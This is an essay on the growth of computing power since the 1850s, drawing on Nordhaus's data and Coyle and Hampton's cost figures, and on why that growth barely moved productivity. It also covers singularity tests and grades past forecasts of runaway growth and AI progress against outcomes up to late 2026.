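Nordhaus gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation in the 1850s to the computers of 2006. To cover them all, he joined several measures end to end. For the oldest devices he used the time they took to add numbers. For recent ones he used benchmarks, which are sets of standard programs such as chess, file compression and crash simulation. In between came formulas that combine several features of a machine, including this one by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

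power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

Word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. The numerator estimates how much information one instruction delivers, and the denominator is the average time per instruction, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the score, while doubling the memory adds only one to the numerator, so the score depends mostly on speed.

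The evidence for the earliest devices is thin. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which sold calculators and so had an interest in the result, reported that a clerk who took nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand needed only a minute and a half with a calculator, a sixfold gain. For the abacus, Nordhaus used results from a 1946 contest in Tokyo. A Japanese champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. Ordinary users were much slower, and the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% above pencil and paper.

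Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, which matters little in a total of trillions. More seriously, small errors at each join in Nordhaus's chained scale could add up. To check, Nordhaus had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. This direct measurement put the computer at 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 410 billion on the chained scale. The check covers only arithmetic, and the scale probably understates progress in everything else, because no number of clerks could have done some of the things that computers do now.

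By 2006, computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as manual calculation. The same amount of computing cost about a seven-trillionth as much after inflation, and about a 73-trillionth as much relative to wages.

Almost all of this growth came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the cost of computing had been falling by no more than about 3% a year, much like costs in the rest of the economy. The best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, though nearby years fit almost as well. Engineers were then replacing mechanical calculators with relays and vacuum tubes, and working out how to store programs in memory. From 1945, the computing a dollar could buy grew by about 57% a year, doubling every year and a half.

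AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several data sets and finds similar growth since the 1940s, with instructions per second rising about tenfold every five years. Some of the agreement comes from shared data, since Nordhaus and at least one other study relied heavily on Moravec's figures. When growth is measured by arithmetic on long numbers instead, a tenfold increase took nearly eight years.

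### Costs since 2000

Coyle and Hampton continued the record to 2022, separating ordinary processors from graphics chips, which most AI systems now use. Converted to ordinary percentages, the cost of a given amount of computing fell at these rates:

| Period | Ordinary processors | Graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% a year | No data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% a year | 28% a year, from 2006 |
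| 2015–2022 | 3% a year | 17% a year |

Heat is one reason for the slowdown. Until about 2004, engineers could put more transistors on a chip of the same size without increasing its power use. When they no longer could, clock speeds stalled, and makers put several processors on each chip instead. This helps only with work that can be split among processors. On one test of how quickly a processor finishes a single scientific task, the cost of computing rose after 2015.

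The overall rate therefore depends on how much work moved to graphics chips, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton calculated the rate under several assumptions. If these chips still did only about 5% of the work by 2022, the combined cost fell by about 4% a year after 2015. If they did half, the cost fell by about 17% a year.

The newest figures cover only AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate is based on only twelve quarters of data and has an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%.

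Nobody keeps a count of all the world's computing power, but Epoch AI has recently estimated the total for AI chips. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the AI chips sold by the start of 2026 matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22.

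Annual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold now, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. If total computing power grew as fast as sales, it would equal about 35 million H100s by December 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

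### What else changed

Nordhaus estimated how much computing power was available for each hour that Americans worked. His estimates look strange beside ordinary measures of living standards. The income figures below, in 1990 dollars, are rounded from estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| United States | 1900 | 1950 | About 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per hour worked (pencil and paper = 1) | 0.001 | About 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
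| Income per person | $4,100 | $9,600 | $30,000 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 47 years | 68 years | 78 years |

In the first half of the twentieth century, computing power per hour of work grew a thousandfold, income per person grew 2.3-fold (about 1.7% a year), and life expectancy rose by 21 years. In the next 55 years, computing power grew a trillionfold, income roughly tripled (about 2.1% a year), and life expectancy rose by another ten years. Life expectancy rose faster before computers mainly because clean water, vaccines and better food reduced child deaths.

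These comparisons show that human welfare does not grow in simple proportion to computing power. They can't show what computers caused, since incomes might have grown more slowly without computers.

Nordhaus gives two reasons why the effect was so small. First, when something becomes a trillion times cheaper, people use it for less and less valuable things, so the last calculation is worth only about what it costs. Second, how much the economy gains from improving one kind of equipment depends on how much of that equipment there is. Computers, software and office machines made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If all of this equipment had been improving at the pace of computers in 2000, it would have added only about a third of a percentage point to annual economic growth, since capital earns roughly a third of national income.

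### Solow's remark and the productivity puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour grew almost 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, then only about half as fast while companies were filling their offices with computers.

One explanation is delay. A company that buys computers also has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work, and until then it pays the costs without getting the benefits. For a while, the evidence fitted this explanation. From 1995 to 2005 US output per hour again grew by about 3% a year, and a 2013 research review cited by Coyle and Hampton concluded that information technology had a major role in the recovery. But growth then fell back to about 1.5%, even though people were buying smartphones and companies were moving to cloud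 computing.

Slower progress in chips can't explain that second slowdown, which began roughly ten years before the main slowdown in computing. Coyle and Hampton date the computing slowdown to about 2015.

Another explanation is that the statistics miss much of what computers provide, especially when it is free. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that the error must be small. Businesses buy about three-quarters of all information technology, and if it helps an airline fill its planes, the gain appears in the airline's output. The statistics can miss only the gains from consumers' purchases, which make up about 2.5% of GDP. He concluded that if the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, surely an upper limit, they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points.

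This is an arithmetic mistake, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. Nordhaus's estimate for free internet services also looks too low. He valued the personal time that Americans spent online at $135 billion a year, but the assumptions he lists give about $400 billion. That would raise the error in annual growth from 0.04 points to about 0.11. The corrected figures total over a third of a point, perhaps a quarter of the slowdown after 2005.

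Even so, mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it has got worse. Statisticians also missed much of the value of indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics, and the economist Robert Gordon argues that those unmeasured gains were far larger than the ones from computers.

The third explanation is bottlenecks. Faster computers help little when something else limits output, such as skilled staff, management, materials or the time it takes to run a trial. Coyle and Hampton favour this account and cite evidence that only a minority of firms have turned digital technology into higher productivity. The bottleneck account fits the long record best because it explains why the same machines helped in some decades and firms but not in others. It also raises the question of what would happen if computers could do the work that is now the bottleneck.

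### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus turned this question into a model of economic growth. In the simplest version, the economy makes its output Y from labour L and information capital K, meaning computers and software, whose quality A improves quickly:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace labour with capital when capital gets cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, businesses still need nearly as many workers as before, so labour takes almost all the income, α shrinks towards zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth is steady.

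If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output depends almost entirely on capital. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, and part of that output goes into making more capital, so the growth rate keeps rising. Nordhaus ran an example with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improved by 10% a year, and growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, even though workers received a share of output that was shrinking towards zero.

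An economy approaching a singularity should show certain signs well beforehand. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year, and looked for seven of these signs in US data up to about 2014.

| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the products whose prices fall fastest | On average, a slightly shrinking share | Negative |
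| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Negative |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster | Relative to wages, prices fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
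| Information capital becomes a growing share of all capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but called this tentative and invited others to repeat the tests. The two positive results are also weaker than they look. Some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or to measurement errors, and computers made up a smaller share of capital in 2012 than in 1990.

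Members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the paper in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. One commenter accepted that the tests were evidence against a singularity soon, but thought they relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change. The commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50% on economic grounds alone, which is much less dismissive than Nordhaus's wording.

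The tests also depend on the elasticity in the model, and other models produce runaway growth in other ways. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), companies gather data as they produce, use it to automate more tasks, and invest the proceeds in more capital. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they can drive output to infinity in a finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. This doesn't require labour and capital to be easy substitutes in Nordhaus's sense. Such an economy might fail some of his tests while heading for very fast growth, though a theoretical model can't show that the real economy works this way.

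### The record in 2026

Nordhaus's data end before the AI boom, and the newest productivity figures don't yet show a break from past trends. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, above the average after 2005 but below the rate of the late 1990s.

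Most of AI's effect on the US economy so far has come from building it rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, he put the total at about 0.6%. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

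AI has gone furthest in programming, and the bottleneck is easy to see there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not keep up with even the extra releases. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Programs written with AI may also be less valuable on average than those people would have written anyway.

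### Is the past a fair comparison?

People who expect continuity can point out that computing power has doubled about 41 times since the days of pencil and paper, while the economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. The reasons for this steady growth still apply. As computing gets cheaper, people put it to less valuable uses, and the tasks it can't do become the bottleneck. On this view, another trillionfold increase should bring better products and some lost jobs, much as the last one did.

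This argument is weakened by resting on a single history. If a hundred separate worlds had each passed through 41 doublings safely, that would be strong evidence, but one world that has done so could still be approaching a threshold. A plausible threshold is the capacity of the human brain, for which Nordhaus gives an estimate of about 10^18 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers reached that speed only in 2022. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by several orders of magnitude, but if this one is right, nearly all the past growth took place while even the fastest machine was slower than one person's brain.

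The opposing argument, that earlier computers only assisted human thought whereas new ones could replace it, is not quite true. In the 19th century companies paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add long columns of figures in their heads. John D. Rockefeller was one before he went into oil. Adding machines replaced them completely. But computers did not replace people at everything, so there was always other work for the former calculators to do and for their employers to spend money on. The comparison with the past fails only if machines become able to do that other work too.

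Automating all of a process speeds it up far more than automating most of it. Suppose machines do a share s of a process instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The process then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If adding up figures took 5% of an office's time in 1900, a machine that did it instantly would have made the office only about 5% more productive. At a share of 90%, the process runs ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. A steadily rising share can therefore produce a century of modest gains followed by a very large one.

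In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Even if Claude's share took no time, the whole would go at most 35% faster, and the gain would be smaller if supervision takes time. Claude's share grew much faster than earlier office technology spread, though a speedup of this size would not break with the past. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude may have taken over the easiest tasks first.

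Something similar has happened in mathematics. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, so most of the acknowledgements still described AI as an assistant.

Productivity could keep growing at about its old pace even if machines did all the thinking. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a leading economist and computing pioneer, predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can, yet expected productivity growth not to accelerate much. Nordhaus thinks this was a mistake, because machines that could duplicate people would make productivity grow much faster. His argument is convincing for work that is mainly thinking. It is weaker where experiments, construction or legal approval set the pace, since cells in an experiment, for example, would still need time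 to grow if a machine replaced the scientist.

The two views lead to different predictions as automation spreads. If the past is a good guide, Claude's share of Anthropic's research should level off, or the company's progress should hardly speed up as the share rises, because computing power and experiments limit progress. A share of 90% with progress only a third faster would be strong evidence for continuity. If machines can replace researchers, progress should speed up roughly in line with the formula, and keep speeding up when the company stops hiring.

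In the wider economy, the most useful measurements are of finished results, such as working software that people choose to install or new drugs that pass their trials. If AI is removing the bottlenecks, these results should start to catch up with the amount of code and text it produces. What happens to people whose work AI takes over also matters. The lightning calculators' successors found other jobs, so a growing group of skilled workers who could find no work that machines didn't do more cheaply would be a departure from the historical record.

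National growth figures will probably be the last evidence to settle whether growth will break from its past trend. In Nordhaus's example, growth took 70 years to rise off the chart, and an economy early in that period would look much like the American economy in 2026. A year of ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence against a coming break, but several years of productivity growth above 5% would be hard to explain as a continuation of the past trend.

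## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Some people who expected runaway growth predicted when it would happen. Several of those dates have passed, and others are close enough to assess the forecasts provisionally.

### Infinite population on Friday the 13th

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Growth had sped up over that period, and they put this down to communication. People who can communicate join forces against nature, so a larger population copes better and grows faster per head. If N is the number of people and t is the date, then

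dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, the date at which the population N reaches infinity. Because k is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves. Ord's equation for an intelligence explosion has the same form, and the population fit corresponds to an r of about 2.

The exact day was a joke, since the estimated date had a margin of error of five and a half years. Population would become infinite only if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and von Foerster and colleagues wanted people to prevent that by having just over two children per family.

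The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations figures.

| Date | People, on the curve | People, actual | Yearly growth, on the curve | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| January 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% | 0.8% |

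On 13 November 2026, the forecast's due date, there were still about 8.3 billion people. Yet for more than thirty years the forecast had seemed on course. Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in *Science* in 1987, found that population was ahead of the forecast curve, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the same for 1994. By then population was growing only half as fast as the curve required, but it had grown faster than the curve in earlier decades, so checking only the total did not reveal the slowdown.

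Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) traces the failure to the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. Until then, more people had produced more inventions, which had allowed the population to grow further. Once families had fewer children, more inventions no longer led to more people. Alexander suggests that AI may restore the loop by letting money produce more researchers without more births.

A good fit could not have revealed this in advance, because very different curves fit the same data. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, points out that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well, and its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, fits a curve on which population levels off. Population had doubled fewer than five times in all of von Foerster and colleagues' data, and their curve required infinitely many doublings in the next 68 years. They felt safe extrapolating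 to 2026 because it was only 4% further from the birth of Christ than their last data point.

People still make such extrapolations, sometimes as a warning. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the podcaster Rob Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP by early 2028 if it kept growing as it did in early 2026. Revenue growth has already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third.

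### Good, Vinge and Moravec on thinking machines

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and in December 2026, about 26 years after the century ended, no machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. One wrong forecast at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence about Good's judgement.

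In 1993, Vinge extended the trend in computer hardware and predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year forecast failed in 2023, but the one with fixed dates has four years left and may well turn out right.

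Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds did stall at about that time, but computing power kept growing. He expected one sign of the singularity's approach to be machines taking over increasingly high-level jobs until true technological unemployment set in. Machines have taken over much of the work of programming, but national employment figures show no large effect so far.

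His starting point was uncertain too. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another minority thought they might be ten orders of magnitude short. Moravec estimated the brain's speed at ten trillion operations per second by comparing the retina with computer vision programs and scaling up. The fastest supercomputers reached that speed soon after 2000, but they were not nearly as capable as a person.

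In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) set out a timetable for four generations of general-purpose robots. He assumed that computing power would keep growing a thousandfold every twenty years and that robots would follow roughly the same path as animal evolution.

| Due | Instructions per second | New ability | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1 billion (reptile) | Moves around buildings and handles everyday objects | Missed; the household robots of 2010 mostly vacuumed floors |
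| 2010–2020 | 30 billion (mammal) | Learns from its mistakes on the job | Missed as a mass product |
| 2020–2030 | 1 trillion (primate) | Simulates its surroundings and practises tasks in advance | Open; laboratories train robots this way |
| 2030–2040 | 3 trillion (human) | Reasons and understands language | Early, but in software without a body |

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. A current AI chip does about a thousand times as many operations per second as his third generation of robots needed, though its operations are simpler than the instructions he counted. The robots did not arrive on schedule, and machines gained abilities in a different order from the one he expected. Moravec knew that reasoning was easier for machines than seeing and moving, and he expected AI programs to reason superhumanly by the 2030s. He still expected language understanding to come last,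 because he thought a machine would grasp words better if it could picture the things they referred to. Language models learned mainly from text, and they could hold conversations long before any robot could do housework.

### Bell and Gray on hardware and software

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gordon Bell and Jim Gray forecast the state of computing in 2047. Bell had designed minicomputers, Gray was an expert on databases, and both worked at Microsoft. They called it safe to predict that computers would become at least 100,000 times more powerful in fifty years. If growth continued at 60% a year, they would become 10 billion times more powerful.

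The forecasts' fifty years are more than half over, and how accurate they look depends on what counts as a computer. The bold forecast, growth of 60% a year, implied a 31,000-fold gain between 2000 and 2022. The cautious one, spread evenly over the fifty years, implied about 160-fold. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, the computing that a dollar buys on an ordinary processor rose only about 95-fold. Someone who switched to graphics chips in 2006 would have gained about 800-fold, well above the cautious forecast but far below the bold one. The fastest supercomputers beat the bold forecast, with a millionfold gain from 1997 to 2022, but their owners also spent much more on them.

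Bell found that his hardware forecasts had usually been conservative and his software forecasts optimistic. In 1975 he predicted that a million-dollar computer system would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He was right about the price but did not foresee that cheap computers would sell in the hundreds of millions. In 1960 he gave up research on speech recognition because he thought useful progress would take 20 years, and it took nearly twice as long. In 1969 a panel of experts advising the US Navy expected some form of voice input and output to be in common use by 1978.

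Several of the forecasts in the 1997 paper have come due or can be marked early:

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A personal computer on one chip, with built-in speech recognition | 2002 | Missed on speech |
| Users spend a quarter of their time "telepresent" | 2007 | Probably missed for video calls; arguable if email counts, as it did for Bell |
| Speech input and output in everything electronic, including toys and watches | 2010 | Missed |
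| Memory chips of 8 gigabytes, from an industry plan | 2010 | Missed; the largest held about half a gigabyte |
| A computer fast enough to draw *Toy Story* in real time, at 100 trillion operations per second | About 2030 | Early; a graphics card for games reached that speed in 2025 |
| No computer can pass for a person on video | 2047 | Open, but faked video calls have already fooled people |

Bell's rule holds for speech and for the *Toy Story* computer. It fails for the memory chips, where a hardware plan was too optimistic, and probably for the last forecast, where Bell and Gray underestimated software. The rule came from decades when the whole industry worked to keep hardware on a known trend, while speech recognition still needed discoveries nobody could schedule. Once the hardware trend weakened and researchers found methods that improved with more data and computing power, there was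 less reason to expect the same errors.

Bell and the AI researcher Raj Reddy also had two bets due in 2003. One was on whether AI would have affected society as much as the transistor had, and the other was on whether people could buy a production car that drove itself. Neither had happened by then.

### Kurzweil's marks

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made scores of predictions for 2009 and 2019, based on the idea that technology improves exponentially. He later counted 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 on another count. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them. Of the ratings given by nine volunteers, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% "true" and 57% "false".

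The predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the assessors judged 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. All 34 assessors judged five predictions plainly false, all of them about virtual reality or long-distance touch. They thought the most accurate prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true for a while in 2020, but only because of a pandemic.

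These percentages depend a lot on how the assessor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and then that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the credit for predicting that most roads would stay the same. Linked statements also tend to be right or wrong together, so a forecaster who expects chips to improve and writes ten predictions about them instead of one gives that expectation ten times the weight in the score.

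Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, since the predictions were specific. When readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could calculate it. It would be better to compare the predictions with what other informed people expected in 1999, but few of them wrote down anything as definite. The gap between Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions and other assessors' marks is easier to interpret, because they were all marking the same book. Some of the gap may exist because assessors didn't know about the latest products, but probably not most of it.

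Kurzweil's experience was the opposite of Bell's. One commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology, expecting carbon nanotube chips, for instance, while his software predictions for 2019 held up better. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good only a few years before the deadline.

### The next thousand years, as seen in 2001

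The March 2001 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, which carried the joke about robots and cockroaches, collected forecasts for the next thousand years. Diane Crawford wrote in *Editorial* that it had more than 60 contributors. They foresaw software that never crashes, cyborgs and human lifespans of hundreds of years. Bell and Gray contributed an essay on digital immortality. None of the long-range forecasts can be checked for centuries.

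The essays' shorter-range claims are easier to check. In the abstracts printed by Communications of the ACM (2001), one author expected the computers of "our long-term future" to perform a billion billion operations per second and to look very different from the massively parallel machines of the time. A massively parallel supercomputer reached that speed in 2022, 21 years into the thousand-year period the essays cover. Another author predicted that mobile computing would dominate the internet industry, and it did after about fifteen years. A third expected people to print their own chips on a desktop machine, which they still cannot do.

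The essay on cryptography calls a thousand-year forecast daunting because the field is so narrow. It treats predicting the future of codes as a different sort of problem from predicting whether sentient life will be made of carbon or silicon. Narrow forecasts do feel harder, because the forecaster can see how they might go wrong. A forecast about the fate of all sentient life can fail in even more ways, but fewer of them come to mind.

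### Forecasts that ran late

The 2001 issue also cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and then flew in 1903. Recent forecasts about AI have also mostly erred by predicting that advances would take longer than they did.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the growth of computing power to estimate when AI would match human abilities. She made five guesses at how much computing this would take, based on biological comparisons such as the capacity of the brain, and worked out when developers could afford it. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her premises were impressively right but her date was about twenty years too late. She had assumed that better methods would halve the computing required every two or three years, while recent estimates put the halving time at a few months.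 The verdict is provisional because it compares her forecast with newer forecasts, not with the actual arrival of human-level AI.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded forecasts whose dates had passed or that events had already surpassed. Todd is a writer on AI who had been on a forecasting panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
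| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
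| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not yet large (most forecasters) | Not yet large |

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving any of these problems by the end of 2027. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

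He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he half expected it to fall back to the old rate. He also misread low test scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The most publicised predictions give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks them, and of the five that had come due by August 2026, only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included claims that by the end of 2025 AI would be smarter than any human and would write 90% of code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, so the second claim was perhaps a year early for the workplace where it was most likely to come true. Five forecasts are far too few for a meaningful success rate, and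 the most publicised predictions are probably among the boldest. The two scorecards are compatible if most people underestimated AI progress and the most famous people overestimated it.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have changed their dates several times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly moved their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. In November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

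Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Simple trend lines gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their model gave February 2027 when limited to runs that matched the 1.7 figure.

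A result with such a low probability under the model suggests that something is wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion, so the February date is hard to trust. The trend lines are simpler, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check it.

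Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the companies' earlier statements should already have persuaded people, and that some are now overreacting. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than it does on tests, and that the gap with the forecasts widened between June and October 2026. The three test results in Todd's table don't rebut this, since Naam's objection is that AI does worse in real work than on tests. The revenue figure is better evidence, because customers pay for work they find useful. So is the solution to the mathematical problem, which nobody had solved before.

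### Who chooses the forecasts and who marks them

Todd, Kurzweil and Bell each graded their own forecasts. Todd and Bell reported misses that hurt their reputations, so self-grading is not always lenient. It is more trustworthy when the forecaster fixed the dates and wording beforehand. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) published predictions with dates running to 2050 and promised to grade them every year, which leaves little room to reinterpret them.

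A forecast with no date can come true, but it can't be proved wrong. In 1962 the engineer Harry Olson said there was no doubt that machines would one day translate speech in one language into speech in another. He was right, but it took about half a century, so anyone who invested because of his forecast would have waited a long time for a return.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Bell and Gray repeat the story that IBM's Thomas Watson predicted in 1943 that the country needed only five computers, though historians have found no record of him saying so. People still tell that story because it is funny, and they remember von Foerster's forecast because of its date, though later accounts have tended to leave out its condition. Time magazine's 1960 report, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, listed several conditions, but a recent Sciencing headline, *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World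 Is Going To End*, included none of them.

Successful forecasts become famous in the same way. In 2021 Kokotajlo described what AI would be like in each of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts how much of it came true. He also made errors, such as expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022. If a thousand people had published such forecasts, the best would look impressive even if everyone had been guessing. Kokotajlo's forecast was so detailed that luck probably doesn't explain all of its success, but readers found it after it had succeeded and didn't see how many similar forecasts failed.

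Even careful studies can have this problem. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions, including ones by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who were sceptical of AI. Including sceptics is an improvement on most scorecards, but all five predictions were already famous.

### Abilities, consequences and endings

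Forecasts of what machines will do have been more accurate than forecasts of the consequences. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist, and that the profession would disappear. Machines now read many kinds of scan, but radiologists still have plenty of work. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked people and only interpreted images.

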